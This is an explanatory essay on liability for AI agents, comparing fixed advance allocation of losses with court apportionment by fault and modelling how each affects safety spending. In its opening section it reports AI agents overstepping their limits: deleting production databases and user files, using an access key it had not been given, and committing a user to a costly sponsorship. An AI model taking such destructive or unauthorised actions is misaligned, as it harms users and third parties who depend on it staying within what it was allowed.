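# Assigning Fault in Advance or Judging It Afterward: Liability and Investment in AI Safety

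## What does it mean to assign fault in advance or to judge it afterward?

Liability law determines who pays when one party's activity harms another. This question has become more urgent for artificial intelligence since companies began selling AI agents, systems that use software tools to plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal. Several firms and people usually contribute to what an agent does. If it causes harm, a legislature or a contract may already have settled which of them pays, or a court may afterward divide the loss according to what each of them did. Economists and lawyers have long asked which approach makes firms take more care with ordinary products, and now the question for AI is which leads to more spending on systems that behave as intended.

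Suppose an accounting firm subscribes to an AI agent that organizes its files. An employee tells the agent to "clean up the bakery's folder", meaning to sort the documents. The agent deletes them, including the only copy of three years of sales records. The bakery, a client of the firm, spends $100,000 rebuilding the records.

This case has four parties. The developer is the company that trained the underlying AI model. The deployer is the company that built the model into a filing service and sold it (here a separate firm, though developers often deploy their own models). The accounting firm is the user, because it gave the agent its task. The bakery is the victim. It has no contract with the developer or the deployer, and may not even know that an AI system was handling its records. Victims differ a good deal in how much they know about the AI system involved. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability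 for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous car with a hospital patient who comes under the care of an AI system without knowing it.

The bakery is invented, but real agents have done similar things. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) relates the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, which took about nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data, but PocketOS had about 30 hours of disruption, and according to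 ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* the deletion also caused serious trouble for the rental companies. Anthropic was the developer, Cursor's maker Anysphere the deployer, and PocketOS both the user and a victim. Railway fits none of the four roles neatly, and real cases will often involve an extra party like this.

### What each party could have spent

Safety investment is spending that lowers the chance or size of a harm, and in the bakery's case every party could have done some.

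The developer could have trained the model to be more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a coding model, warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous deletion. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered the user's edits. So it trained the new model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. A developer can also pay to monitor its models in use. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever the model used tools for outside customers, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". The overview gives no dollar figure, which is typical of public information about such spending.

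With ordinary engineering, the deployer could have made the agent ask before deleting anything, or kept deleted files for a few days. After an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's database in July 2025, the company separated test databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data and added a mode in which the agent only plans, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Railway had a similar gap. A customer who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway extended the 48-hour window to programs after the PocketOS deletion, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

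The accounting firm could have written a clearer instruction, kept a backup or given the agent less access. People tend to blame users for giving agents too much access, not always fairly. The agent at PocketOS used a digital key that opened everything in the company's Railway account. Narrower keys existed, but Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, concedes that the process for creating a key did not make the right choice obvious. Crane told his critics that he had never given the agent the key and that the agent had found it. The user's part is clearer in a case from July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac and acknowledged that he had switched on a mode that let the agent run directly on his computer.

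Even the bakery could have kept a copy. Several of these precautions would probably each have saved the records on its own, so it is hard to say whose omission caused the loss.

### What the bakery would have to prove

In the United States, the bakery would ordinarily seek compensation by suing for negligence. A party is liable for negligence only if it took less than reasonable care. The claim has four elements.

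- **Duty.** The defendant must have owed the bakery a duty of care. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that everyone owes this duty to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. A contract can sometimes limit the duty, but the duty does not depend on one, so the bakery can sue a developer it has never dealt with.
- **Breach.** The defendant must have fallen below the standard of care, the level of precaution that the court considers reasonable. If competing file agents all ask before deleting and this one did not, the bakery has good evidence against the deployer, because courts give considerable weight to industry practice.
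- **Causation.** The breach must have led to the loss. If the employee would have clicked "yes" on any warning without reading it, the missing warning made no difference. The loss must also have been foreseeable.
- **Damages.** The bakery must have suffered a loss that the court can compensate, here the $100,000. Even this could be disputed, since American courts often refuse tort damages for purely financial loss, and it is not settled that deleted data counts as damaged property.

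Foreseeability may be the hardest of these for AI agents. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) writes that the human typically controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao argues that in such cases neither the user nor the developer can predict the particular steps the agent will take. Other scholars reply that foreseeing the general kind of failure is enough. Developers' own publications seem to support the second view. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. A developer that has published such a warning would have trouble arguing that a deletion by its agent was unforeseeable.

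Strict liability removes the question of breach, so a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The bakery would still have to show that the agent caused its loss. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and in a weaker form to defective products. It is doubtful that either category covers AI. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts were reluctant to add to the list of dangerous activities and mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, similarly says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts that regard the technology as socially useful are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law.

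If more than one defendant is liable, another rule determines how much the bakery can collect from each. Suppose the court puts 20% of the fault on the developer, 50% on the deployer and 30% on the accounting firm, and the deployer has gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the bakery can collect the whole $100,000 from the developer, which may then try to recover a contribution from the accounting firm. Under proportionate liability, the bakery gets $20,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the accounting firm, and does not recover the other $50,000. Joint and several liability also gives a wealthy developer a reason to care which deployers it sells to and how they use the model, because it might have to pay for their mistakes.

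The AI agent itself cannot be a defendant. Courts enter judgments against legal persons, such as human beings and companies, and American law does not give AI systems that status. The word "agent" can mislead, because in law it means someone who acts on another's behalf, and the standard summary of American agency law, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), defines an agent as a "person". Some scholars have proposed legal personhood for AI, but a judgment against software that owns nothing would leave the bakery without its money and the companies without a reason to spend more on safety. The companies also cannot easily use the agent's independence as an excuse. Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defense.

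### Naming the payer, dividing the loss and requiring precautions

The phrase "assigning fault in advance" is slightly loose, because fault is a judgment about conduct and nobody can make it before the conduct has happened. Under advance allocation, a statute or contract fixes beforehand who will pay, or in what shares, whatever the parties turn out to have done. A statute might make deployers pay for all data that their agents wrongly delete. A developer might also sell its model only to deployers that sign an indemnity, a promise to cover any claim that a victim brings against the developer. The indemnity does not bind the victim, who could still sue the developer, but the developer would pass the bill to the deployer.

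Under apportionment afterward, a court sets each party's share only after the harm has occurred. The court would look at how the developer trained the model, whether the deployer's service asked for confirmation and what the employee typed, then divide the $100,000 according to each party's fault. The 20, 50 and 30% shares above are an example. The deployer might have paid nothing if it had kept deleted files for 48 hours.

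Safety regulation differs from advance allocation, though people often confuse the two because both come before the harm. A regulator might require every agent to hold deleted files for 48 hours, and fine a deployer that ignored the requirement even if no customer lost a file. That requirement alone would not settle who compensates the bakery. The usual vocabulary adds to the confusion. Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish *ex ante* regulation, which mandates safety practices beforehand, from the penalties and damages that come later. Advance allocation has features of both, because the parties know before deployment who will pay, but no money moves until there is a harm.

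In practice, legal systems mix all three. Strict product liability, the most familiar mixture, assigns payment to the maker of a defective product in advance, but the victim still has to convince a court that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss. For the bakery, proving a defect might mean arguing that a reasonable design would have included a confirmation step, which is close to arguing that the deployer was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe American product liability as a blend of strict and negligence-like standards that varies from state to state. Regulation also affects negligence cases, because courts usually treat violating a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, though complying with one is usually not enough to escape liability. A contract can then shift the loss again if the deployer has promised to reimburse the developer for whatever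 the court orders the developer to pay.

### What each party expects to pay

Either approach can affect safety investment only through what each party expects to pay later. By the time anyone pays the bakery, the developer has finished training the model, the deployer has designed its service and the employee has typed the instruction, so the payment itself comes too late to change those decisions.

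Suppose the deployer is deciding whether to add a 48-hour delay to deletions, which would cost $5,000 and lower the chance of the $100,000 loss by eight percentage points. If the deployer expects to bear the whole loss, the delay saves it $8,000 on average and is worth buying. If it expects to bear half, the delay saves it only $4,000, so the deployer has no financial reason to add it. This is true whether it expects to pay half because a contract fixes its share at 50% or because it thinks half of all victims will never sue. The approaches differ in whether the deployer can reduce its share by behaving better. A fixed share stays at 50% even if the deployer adds the delay, but a court might excuse a deployer that had added it. That possibility gives the deployer a reason to add the delay only if it believes the court will notice and give it credit. Economists have a formal model of care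 that shows when such a belief is enough to motivate the deployer.

AI companies have little basis for predicting how courts will rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little or no case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models. They add that tort claims can take years or even decades to reach judgment, and that most viable ones settle first. Deciding in advance who pays would remove part of this uncertainty, though the payer would still have to guess how often its agents will cause harm and how many victims will come forward. Calo still expects negligence law to push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, as he says it has done in computer security. That is an expert's judgment about another field, not a measurement of what AI companies spend.

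This would be difficult to measure because firms have other reasons to take precautions. Railway closed the gap in its deletion command within days of the PocketOS incident, long before any court could have ruled on it. By then Crane's post had drawn millions of views, and Railway had to consider the confidence of its other customers.

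## How does the prospect of paying damages change what a firm spends on safety?

Economists treat safety as something a firm buys. Each dollar of precaution lowers the chance of harm a little, and beyond some point another dollar is not worth spending. Legal scholars such as Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner made this argument informally in the early 1970s, and *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown, 1973) put it in mathematical form. The version below follows *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey by an economist who did much to develop the theory.

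The simplest model has one firm and one victim, who are strangers to each other. Only the firm can affect the risk, and it cares only about its average costs. (Models in which several parties can prevent the harm need more machinery.) Let x be the firm's spending on care, p(x) the chance of harm at that level of spending, and L the size of the harm. The total cost to society is then

x + p(x)L.

Each additional dollar of care lowers p(x), the probability of harm, by less than the one before. The total of care spending and expected harm is therefore smallest where the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. Setting the derivative of this total to zero gives −p′(x*)L = 1, where x* is the efficient level of care and L is the size of the loss. Some harm still occurs at x*, but preventing more of it would cost more than it would save.

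Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that might cause a single accident costing $10 million. The developer can do no special testing, or spend either $100,000 or $300,000 on a testing program. The figures are invented.

| Spending on care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total social cost | Firm's cost under strict liability | Firm's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
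| $0 | 5% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $100,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| $300,000 | 1.5% | $150,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 | $300,000 |

The middle program is best. Its $100,000 removes $300,000 of expected harm, while the extra $200,000 for the larger program removes only another $50,000.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for both the testing and the harm, so its costs are the same as society's and it picks the middle program. Under negligence, suppose the court sets the standard of care at $100,000. A firm that spends nothing must pay for any accident, at an average cost of $500,000. A firm that buys the middle program pays only for the program and would gain nothing by spending more, so the middle program is again the firm's best choice.

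Both rules lead to the same safety investment, but the firm bears $300,000 under strict liability and $100,000 under negligence. The $200,000 difference is the expected harm that remains after reasonable care, which the victim bears under negligence. A company that lobbies for negligence may want to avoid paying for that harm, without intending to take less care. The simple model ignores where the money for safety comes from. In an extension of the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the provider of an AI model liable raises safety investment directly but can also lower it by cutting profits.

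Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it also has to determine what the firm did and what the firm should have done.

### Judge Hand's test

The best-known method for working that out comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944, men from a tug in New York harbor adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier. The barges broke loose soon afterward, and one of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the previous evening. If he had been aboard, he could have reported the leak, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

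In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the injury it would cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand put no figures into the formula, and he ruled only that it was fair to require an attendant aboard the barge during daylight working hours unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. The barge's owner, itself a victim of the accident, failed the test and had to absorb a third of the loss from the sinking.

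*The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2002) points out that Hand was judging a yes-or-no choice, whereas economists since Brown have usually let care vary continuously. To fit the test to their model, those economists compare the cost of each additional precaution with the harm it would prevent. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, accordingly reads P as the change in the probability of injury. The cost B of the middle testing program is $100,000, and the program prevents 3% of $10 million, or $300,000, in expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. Upgrading to the larger program costs another $200,000 but prevents only another $50,000 in expected harm, so a developer may skip the upgrade. A court would wrongly demand the larger program if it compared the program's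 whole cost, $300,000, with the whole $500,000 of expected harm.

Under this reading, Hand's test gives the same level of care as minimizing x + p(x)L. Critics often object that courts do not reason this way, and a jury will rarely have a table like the one above.

### How much of the activity to undertake

Careful firms still cause some accidents, and the number depends on how much they do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the two liability rules affect this level of activity differently, even when courts make no mistakes. Under negligence, a driver who always takes due care never pays for hitting a pedestrian, so he may go for a drive even if he values the trip very little. Under strict liability, he would have to weigh the value of the trip against the expected cost to pedestrians.

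Let z be the activity level, for instance the number of AI products a developer releases, and b(z) the benefit from them. Each release costs x in care and causes p(x)L in expected harm, so society does best when the firm maximizes

b(z) − z[x + p(x)L].

The firm should stop adding releases when one more would bring in less than x* + p(x*)L, the cost of due care plus the expected harm that remains. Under strict liability the firm bears both, so it stops at the right point. Under negligence the firm takes care x* and pays no damages, so it maximizes b(z) − zx*. It keeps going until another release would bring in less than x* alone, which is too far. The excess releases matter more when the remaining harm is large.

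In the testing example, each release needs $100,000 of care and leaves $200,000 of expected harm. Suppose the developer has four possible releases, which would earn $1 million, $400,000, $250,000 and $50,000 before these costs. It goes ahead with the first two under strict liability and the first three under negligence. The third earns the developer $150,000 after paying for care, but leaves society $50,000 worse off once the expected harm is counted.

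Among competing firms, the restraint works through prices. In Shavell's example, strictly liable taxi companies add the cost of accidents to their fares, so people take fewer taxis. Customers who are themselves at risk can give firms some reason to take care even without liability, but only if they know how risky each seller is. If they know only the industry average, a safer firm cannot charge more than a careless one, and no firm has a reason to take care. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) draws a similar distinction for AI between users, who can switch to a competitor if they are harmed, and third parties like the bakery in the earlier example, who are not customers and so have no purchases to withdraw.

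Courts could in principle count excessive activity as negligence. Shavell thought they mostly avoid this because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. He added that the same problem affects anything else courts leave out of the standard of care, giving the example of a firm's research into safety technology. This seems especially important for AI, because if a court asks only whether a developer ran the usual tests, negligence gives the developer little reason to fund research into better alignment methods. Strict liability gives it a reason if it expects the research to reduce the damages it will pay. These are predictions from theory, not findings about AI companies.

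Release decisions fit the definition of an activity level well. They include whether to release a model at all, how many customers get it and how much it may do without supervision. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with certain features given the state of safety knowledge. However, van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could plausibly find a company negligent if it released a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it. A negligence claim would be harder to win against a company that ran every standard evaluation and then released a model that remained dangerous.

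Strict liability, too, has a weakness, because it restrains activity by the right amount only if the firm's own benefit matches society's. If an AI product also benefits people who never pay for it, a developer that pays for all the harm may release too little. Weil thinks such worries are overstated, because a technology as promising as AI would still attract heavy investment if developers had to pay for its harms.

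A negligence rule can also lead a firm to do too little of an activity. Weil quotes an example in which a factory earns $1,000 at low output and causes $110 of harm, or earns $1,100 at high output and causes $130. A taller smokestack would prevent all of the harm for $120. At low output the smokestack costs more than the harm, so the factory is not negligent without it and keeps $1,000. At high output the smokestack costs less than the harm, so the factory must build it and keeps $980. The factory therefore stays small to avoid having to build the smokestack, although society would gain more from the larger, cleaner factory ($980) than from the smaller one ($890 after subtracting the harm). Alignment training resembles the smokestack, since much of its cost is the same however many people use the model.

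Liability must also be truly strict to restrain how much of an activity a firm undertakes. American product liability often is not strict, and for faulty designs it has drifted toward negligence, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Under negligence, a developer that used the best available design would pay nothing for the harm that remained. Liability for abnormally dangerous activities is strict, but courts also require the activity to be uncommon. Shavell (2018) calls this condition a serious mistake because it exempts every dangerous activity that is common. As AI agents spread, they will qualify for that exemption more easily.

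### When the firm expects to pay only part of the harm

So far the firm has expected to pay for all the harm for which it is liable. If it expects to pay only 30% under strict liability, its expected costs are $150,000 with no testing, $160,000 with the middle program and $345,000 with the larger one. It therefore spends nothing on testing, and the chance of an accident is 5% instead of 2%. The middle program would still prevent $300,000 of expected harm, but it would cost the firm $100,000 and save it only $90,000 in damages. The firm would buy the program only if it expected to pay more than a third of the harm.

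Negligence gives the firm a stronger incentive to test in this example, because meeting the standard frees it from liability for all accidents, including those that testing would not have prevented. A firm that skips the testing expects to pay 30% of the $500,000 in harm, or $150,000, while one that meets the standard pays only $100,000 for the program. The firm therefore complies, and would do so as long as it expected to pay more than 20% of the harm.

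That advantage depends on how courts handle causation. If a careless firm pays only for the accidents its carelessness caused, skipping the tests exposes it to 30% of $300,000, or $90,000, and it again spends nothing. But courts often cannot tell which accidents care would have prevented, and they sometimes make a negligent defendant pay for all its accidents.

An AI company might expect to pay for less than the full harm it causes, for several reasons. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, van der Merwe and colleagues note, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Judges sometimes limit damages they regard as enormous, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Small losses often go uncompensated because suing costs too much. In an example from Shavell's survey, a $1 precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 loss from 100% to 1%, but a lawsuit costs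 $200. No victim would sue, so the injurer doesn't take the precaution. An AI agent that made small errors for a million people could create the same problem on a large scale.

In the extreme case, a party expects to pay no damages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

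The traditional remedy is to divide the damages by the chance of paying them. A firm that pays in only 30% of cases would owe about $33.3 million each time it has to pay for a $10 million accident, which restores the original incentive. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) shows that this rule often gives the wrong penalty. One difficulty is that the chance of paying may depend on how careful the firm was, as it does under negligence.

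### When the firm cannot predict the standard of care

The "reasonable care" standard does not specify how much testing a developer must do. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the usual reference on the effects of this vagueness. An earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), contains the derivation.

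Uncertainty about how a court will judge a firm's care has opposite effects on safety spending. A careless firm might escape liability, which weakens its reason to take care. But each extra precaution also improves the firm's chance of persuading the court that it was careful, so a precaution can be worth paying for even if it hardly reduces the harm.

Let q(x) be the chance that a court will find the firm negligent after an accident. The firm now minimizes x + q(x)p(x)L. At the efficient level x*, an additional dollar of care changes the firm's costs by

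1 − q(x*) + q′(x*)p(x*)L.

The first part, 1 − q(x*), is the chance of escaping liability, and it encourages too little care. The last term is negative because q falls as care rises, and it encourages too much care. If the sum is positive, the firm has a reason to spend less than x*, and if it is negative, the firm has a reason to spend more.

Suppose the developer could also buy a $150,000 testing program that lowers the chance of harm to 1.9%. The extra $50,000 prevents only $10,000 of expected harm, so it is a waste for society. But suppose the developer believes a court would find it negligent half the time if it had spent $100,000, and only a tenth of the time if it had spent $150,000. Its expected costs for testing and damages are then $200,000 with the cheaper program and $169,000 with the more expensive one. It buys the more expensive program, perhaps mainly for the documentation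 it could show a court.

Weil's article gives an example of the opposite problem, in which a firm spends too little on safety. A $900 precaution would lower the chance of a $100,000 injury by one percentage point, preventing $1,000 of expected harm. If the precaution does not change the firm's chance of being held liable for an injury, the firm will buy it only if that chance is above 90%. Few courts are likely to be that reliable when the costs and benefits are so close. In general, small errors by courts tend to make firms take too much care and large errors too little, even if courts err equally often in both directions.

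Raising damages is therefore not always the right response to uncertainty. Calfee and Craswell find that where firms already take too much care, the correct multiplier is below one, so courts should award less than the harm. They also point out that the same mathematics applies when a court assigns a defendant a share of the loss that rises with its carelessness, with the share replacing q(x). Apportioning the loss afterward can thus cause too much or too little care, even if everyone knows the formula for the shares.

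Courts' mistakes have simpler effects when firms can predict them. If a developer knows that courts won't hold it negligent for skipping testing, it does no testing. If courts require the $300,000 program, the developer can pay for it, or spend $100,000 and accept $200,000 in expected damages, for the same total. If courts required anything more expensive, the developer would ignore the standard and choose the efficient level of spending. A standard that is too low therefore seems worse for safety than one that is too high. Courts rely heavily on industry practice, so they could set too low a standard for AI if all the leading developers neglected the same precaution.

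Because there is so little case law on general-purpose AI, developers are very uncertain about the standard of care, which points toward too little care. But the last term in the formula grows with the harm that remains after due care, so a developer that expects very large damages might still take more care than is efficient. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is stronger for AI companies.

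### When the firm does not know its own risk

All of these calculations assume that the firm knows p(x). A carmaker can estimate it from years of crashes. A developer with a new model has test results and the records of earlier models. Those records can mislead because a newer model is not always safer in every respect, as with GPT-5.6. Rare and very large harms leave even less of a record, and experts disagree about whether they are likely.

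Weil sees this disagreement as an argument for liability, especially strict liability. Regulators must agree on the risk before they can write a rule, but a strictly liable company can act on its own estimate and will pay damages if that estimate is wrong. The company also usually knows more about its systems than a legislature does.

But the developer might misjudge its risks. Suppose it believes they are a tenth of their true size, 0.5% without testing and 0.2% with the middle program. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $50,000 if it does nothing and $120,000 if it tests. Under negligence, the figures are $50,000 and $100,000. It therefore does no testing under either rule, even though it expects to pay for any harm. Believing a risk is some fraction of its true size has the same effect on the calculation as expecting to pay only that fraction of the damages. Larger damages would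 correct for the mistake only if someone knew how large it was.

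## When several parties can prevent a harm, should their shares be fixed or depend on their conduct?

The calculations so far involved a single firm. At least two firms can usually prevent a harm caused by an AI agent, and what each does depends on the share of the loss it expects to bear.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of causing $1 million in harm (all figures here are invented). The developer can spend $60,000 on extra training that lowers the chance by 10 percentage points. The deployer can spend $30,000 on a confirmation step that lowers it by 5 percentage points.

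| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 20% | 200 | 200 |
| Developer only | 60 | 10% | 100 | 160 |
| Deployer only | 30 | 15% | 150 | 180 |
| Both | 90 | 5% | 50 | 140 |

Each precaution prevents more harm than it costs, so society does best if both firms act.

### Fixed shares

Suppose each firm must pay half of any harm, whatever it did. The training prevents 100 of expected harm but saves the developer only 50 and costs 60, so the developer skips it. The confirmation step saves the deployer 25 but costs 30, so the deployer skips it too. The total is 200, the worst of the four outcomes.

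No other fixed split gets both firms to act. Each firm's precaution pays for itself only if the firm bears more than 60% of the harm, and they cannot both bear that much. If the developer bears the whole loss, it does the training and the deployer does nothing, for a total of 160. If the deployer bears the whole loss, the total is 180.

The same problem appears when firms can choose any level of care. Let sᵢ be one firm's share of the loss and xᵢ its spending on care. The firm minimizes

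xᵢ + sᵢp(x₁, x₂)L,

so it stops spending where −sᵢ(∂p/∂xᵢ)L = 1. The efficient level of care is where −(∂p/∂xᵢ)L = 1. The two conditions match only if sᵢ is 1, and it would have to be 1 for every firm at once.

The economist Bengt Holmström proved a more general version of this in 1982, for a team whose members divide what they produce together. If nobody can observe how hard each member works, no way of dividing the output gets every member to put in the efficient amount of effort. Rasmusen (1987) gives the intuition: a member who shirks keeps the whole benefit of the lighter work, while everyone shares the loss in output. The full proof, which Border goes through in his lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), also covers rules much more complicated than percentages. When output falls, nobody knows who shirked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them.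 In a team of two, total pay would have to fall by about twice as much as output, which is impossible if the members always divide exactly what they produced.

One solution is to drop the requirement that the shares add up to the total. Border shows that the members will make the efficient effort if the team forfeits its pay whenever it misses its target. In the AI example, both firms would act if each had to pay the full 1,000 after an accident, with one payment going to the victim and the other to the state. Ordinary damages cannot do this, because victims usually cannot collect more than they lost.

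Fixed shares are not always so harmful. Under an even split, a firm will still take a precaution that costs less than half of the harm it prevents. If the training had cost 40 and the confirmation step 20, both firms would have acted. The worthwhile precautions that firms skip are those worth taking by a smaller margin. Holmström's result also assumes that the members do not mind risk. Rasmusen found that if members dislike risk, an efficient division exists when they are wealthy enough or their dislike is strong enough.

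### Shares that depend on conduct

Now suppose a court examines what each firm did and makes only careless firms pay. If the deployer adds its confirmation step but the developer skips the training, the developer saves 60 but pays for all the harm, which averages 150. If the developer does the training but the deployer skips its step, the deployer saves 30 but pays 100 on average. Both firms therefore take their precautions, and the total is 140.

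The two firms would not both stay careless, even if each expected the other to share the bill. If both were careless, they would split a bill of 200. The developer could escape liability by spending 60, so it would stay careless only if its share were at most 30%. The deployer would stay careless only if its share were at most 15%. The shares must add up to 100%, so at least one firm would rather take care, and the other would then face the whole bill.

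Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, concluded more generally that if the court sets the standard of care at the efficient level, the rule for dividing a loss between two careless firms does not matter, because neither firm will be careless. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, proves this for any sharing formula, by the same reasoning as in the last paragraph. Firms take care because a careful firm pays nothing. Holmström's result does not apply here because the court can see who was careless, and because the firms' payments need not cover the harm when both were careful, in which case the victim bears the remaining 50.

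Some ways of dividing a loss seem to depend on conduct but still weaken the incentive to take care. *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) concluded that several of the rules American courts were using were inefficient. Their later survey, *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), explains why, using the example of two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. Suppose one firm is careful, the other is not, and the careless firm pays only in proportion to its waste. Nobody can collect the careful firm's share, because that firm was not negligent, so the careless firm pays for only part of the damage it added. In the AI example, a court might find the deployer blameless but still attribute half of the loss to its product. If the developer owes half of the 100 in harm that its carelessness added, it pays 50 and skips the training again. Proportionate liability avoids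 this problem if a blameless firm's share is zero. Joint and several liability also avoids it, because the careless firm owes the full amount.

Under strict liability the firms always compensate the victim in full, but it is hard to decide what their shares should measure. Golding gives the example of two hunters who might hit a bystander. If one fires two shots and the other fires one, the first should pay two-thirds of the loss. Each then expects to pay for exactly the risk he created, so both have the right incentive. In *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, Friedman (2018) proposes a similar rule for accidents generally, under which each party's share would depend on how much its actions raised the chance of the accident.

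The hunters' risks add up, but other risks compound. In the landfill model of Kornhauser and Revesz, each additional ton of waste does more damage than the one before. Suppose the damage is the square of the total tonnage. Two firms that dump one ton each cause damage of 4 and pay 2 each. If one of them dumps a second ton, the damage rises to 9 and that firm pays two-thirds, or 6. It pays 4 more for adding 5 to the damage, and the other firm pays the difference. Both firms therefore dump too much, even though their shares depend on what they did. AI agents probably resemble the landfill more than the hunters, because a model that tends to delete too much does far more damage in a service with broad permissions than in one with narrow permissions.

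All of this is theory, but a 1989 study by White, cited by Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) in the *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics*, offers some evidence from outside AI. In theory, people should take the same care whether a careless victim recovers part of the loss or nothing. White found that people had better incentives to avoid accidents when careless victims recovered nothing, which suggests that sharing a loss can weaken the incentive in practice.

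### What the court can verify

A court can apportion fault accurately only if it can tell whether each firm took its precaution. A confirmation step before deletion is easy to check, because anyone can open the product and see whether it appears. The developer's training is harder to check, since the court would have to establish what it included and whether more of it would have helped.

Suppose the court detects the missing training only one time in three. If the deployer has added its confirmation step, a developer that skips the training expects to pay a third of the 150 in expected harm, or 50. The training costs 60, so the developer skips it. The deployer still adds its step, and the total is 180. If a rule instead held the developer liable in advance, regardless of its care, the total would be 160. In this example, advance allocation does worse than accurate apportionment but better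 than apportionment by a court that misses most of the developer's omissions.

The developer does the training only if the chance of detection is above 40%, since 40% of 150 is 60. If the court charges a careless developer only for the 100 in harm its carelessness added, the chance of detection has to be above 60%. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on what a court can verify. Real courts' accuracy is an empirical question, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies part of it with mock jurors.

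Courts may also know less than firms about what a precaution costs. In Golding's example, a carmaker knows better than any jury how much fuel efficiency it must give up to make a model safer. If a firm's share falls as it takes more care, it has a reason to take at least some of the care the court wants, even when it ignores a standard that is too expensive to meet. A fixed split between careless firms doesn't give them that reason. In general, Golding finds, the best conduct-based rule does at least as well as the best fixed one. But a badly chosen conduct-based rule can do worse than a fixed share.

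The approaches can also be combined. Suppose the developer pays for any harm unless the court finds the deployer careless, in which case the deployer pays. The deployer spends 30 on its confirmation step because skipping it would cost at least 100 in expected damages. The developer, liable for the remaining harm, spends 60 on the training to reduce its expected damages from 150 to 50. Both firms take precautions, and the total expected cost is 140, although the court never has to judge the training. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that the same arrangement between an injurer and a victim leads both to take efficient care if the court sets the victim's standard correctly. For AI, this would mean strict liability for the party whose precautions are hardest to judge and a negligence standard for the others. The result still depends on the court judging the deployer's care correctly.

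Yao favors a fault-based approach to AI agents but accepts a similar limit. The approach works best where a court can reconstruct how the human and the agent planned the task together, and strict liability serves victims better where that evidence is missing. But the firms partly control what evidence exists. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on who may authorize AI agents to act for them, would hold an agent's provider responsible for failing to keep required logs. That penalty would make apportionment more accurate, at least for what the agent did after deployment, but it would help less with training.

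### The cheapest cost avoider

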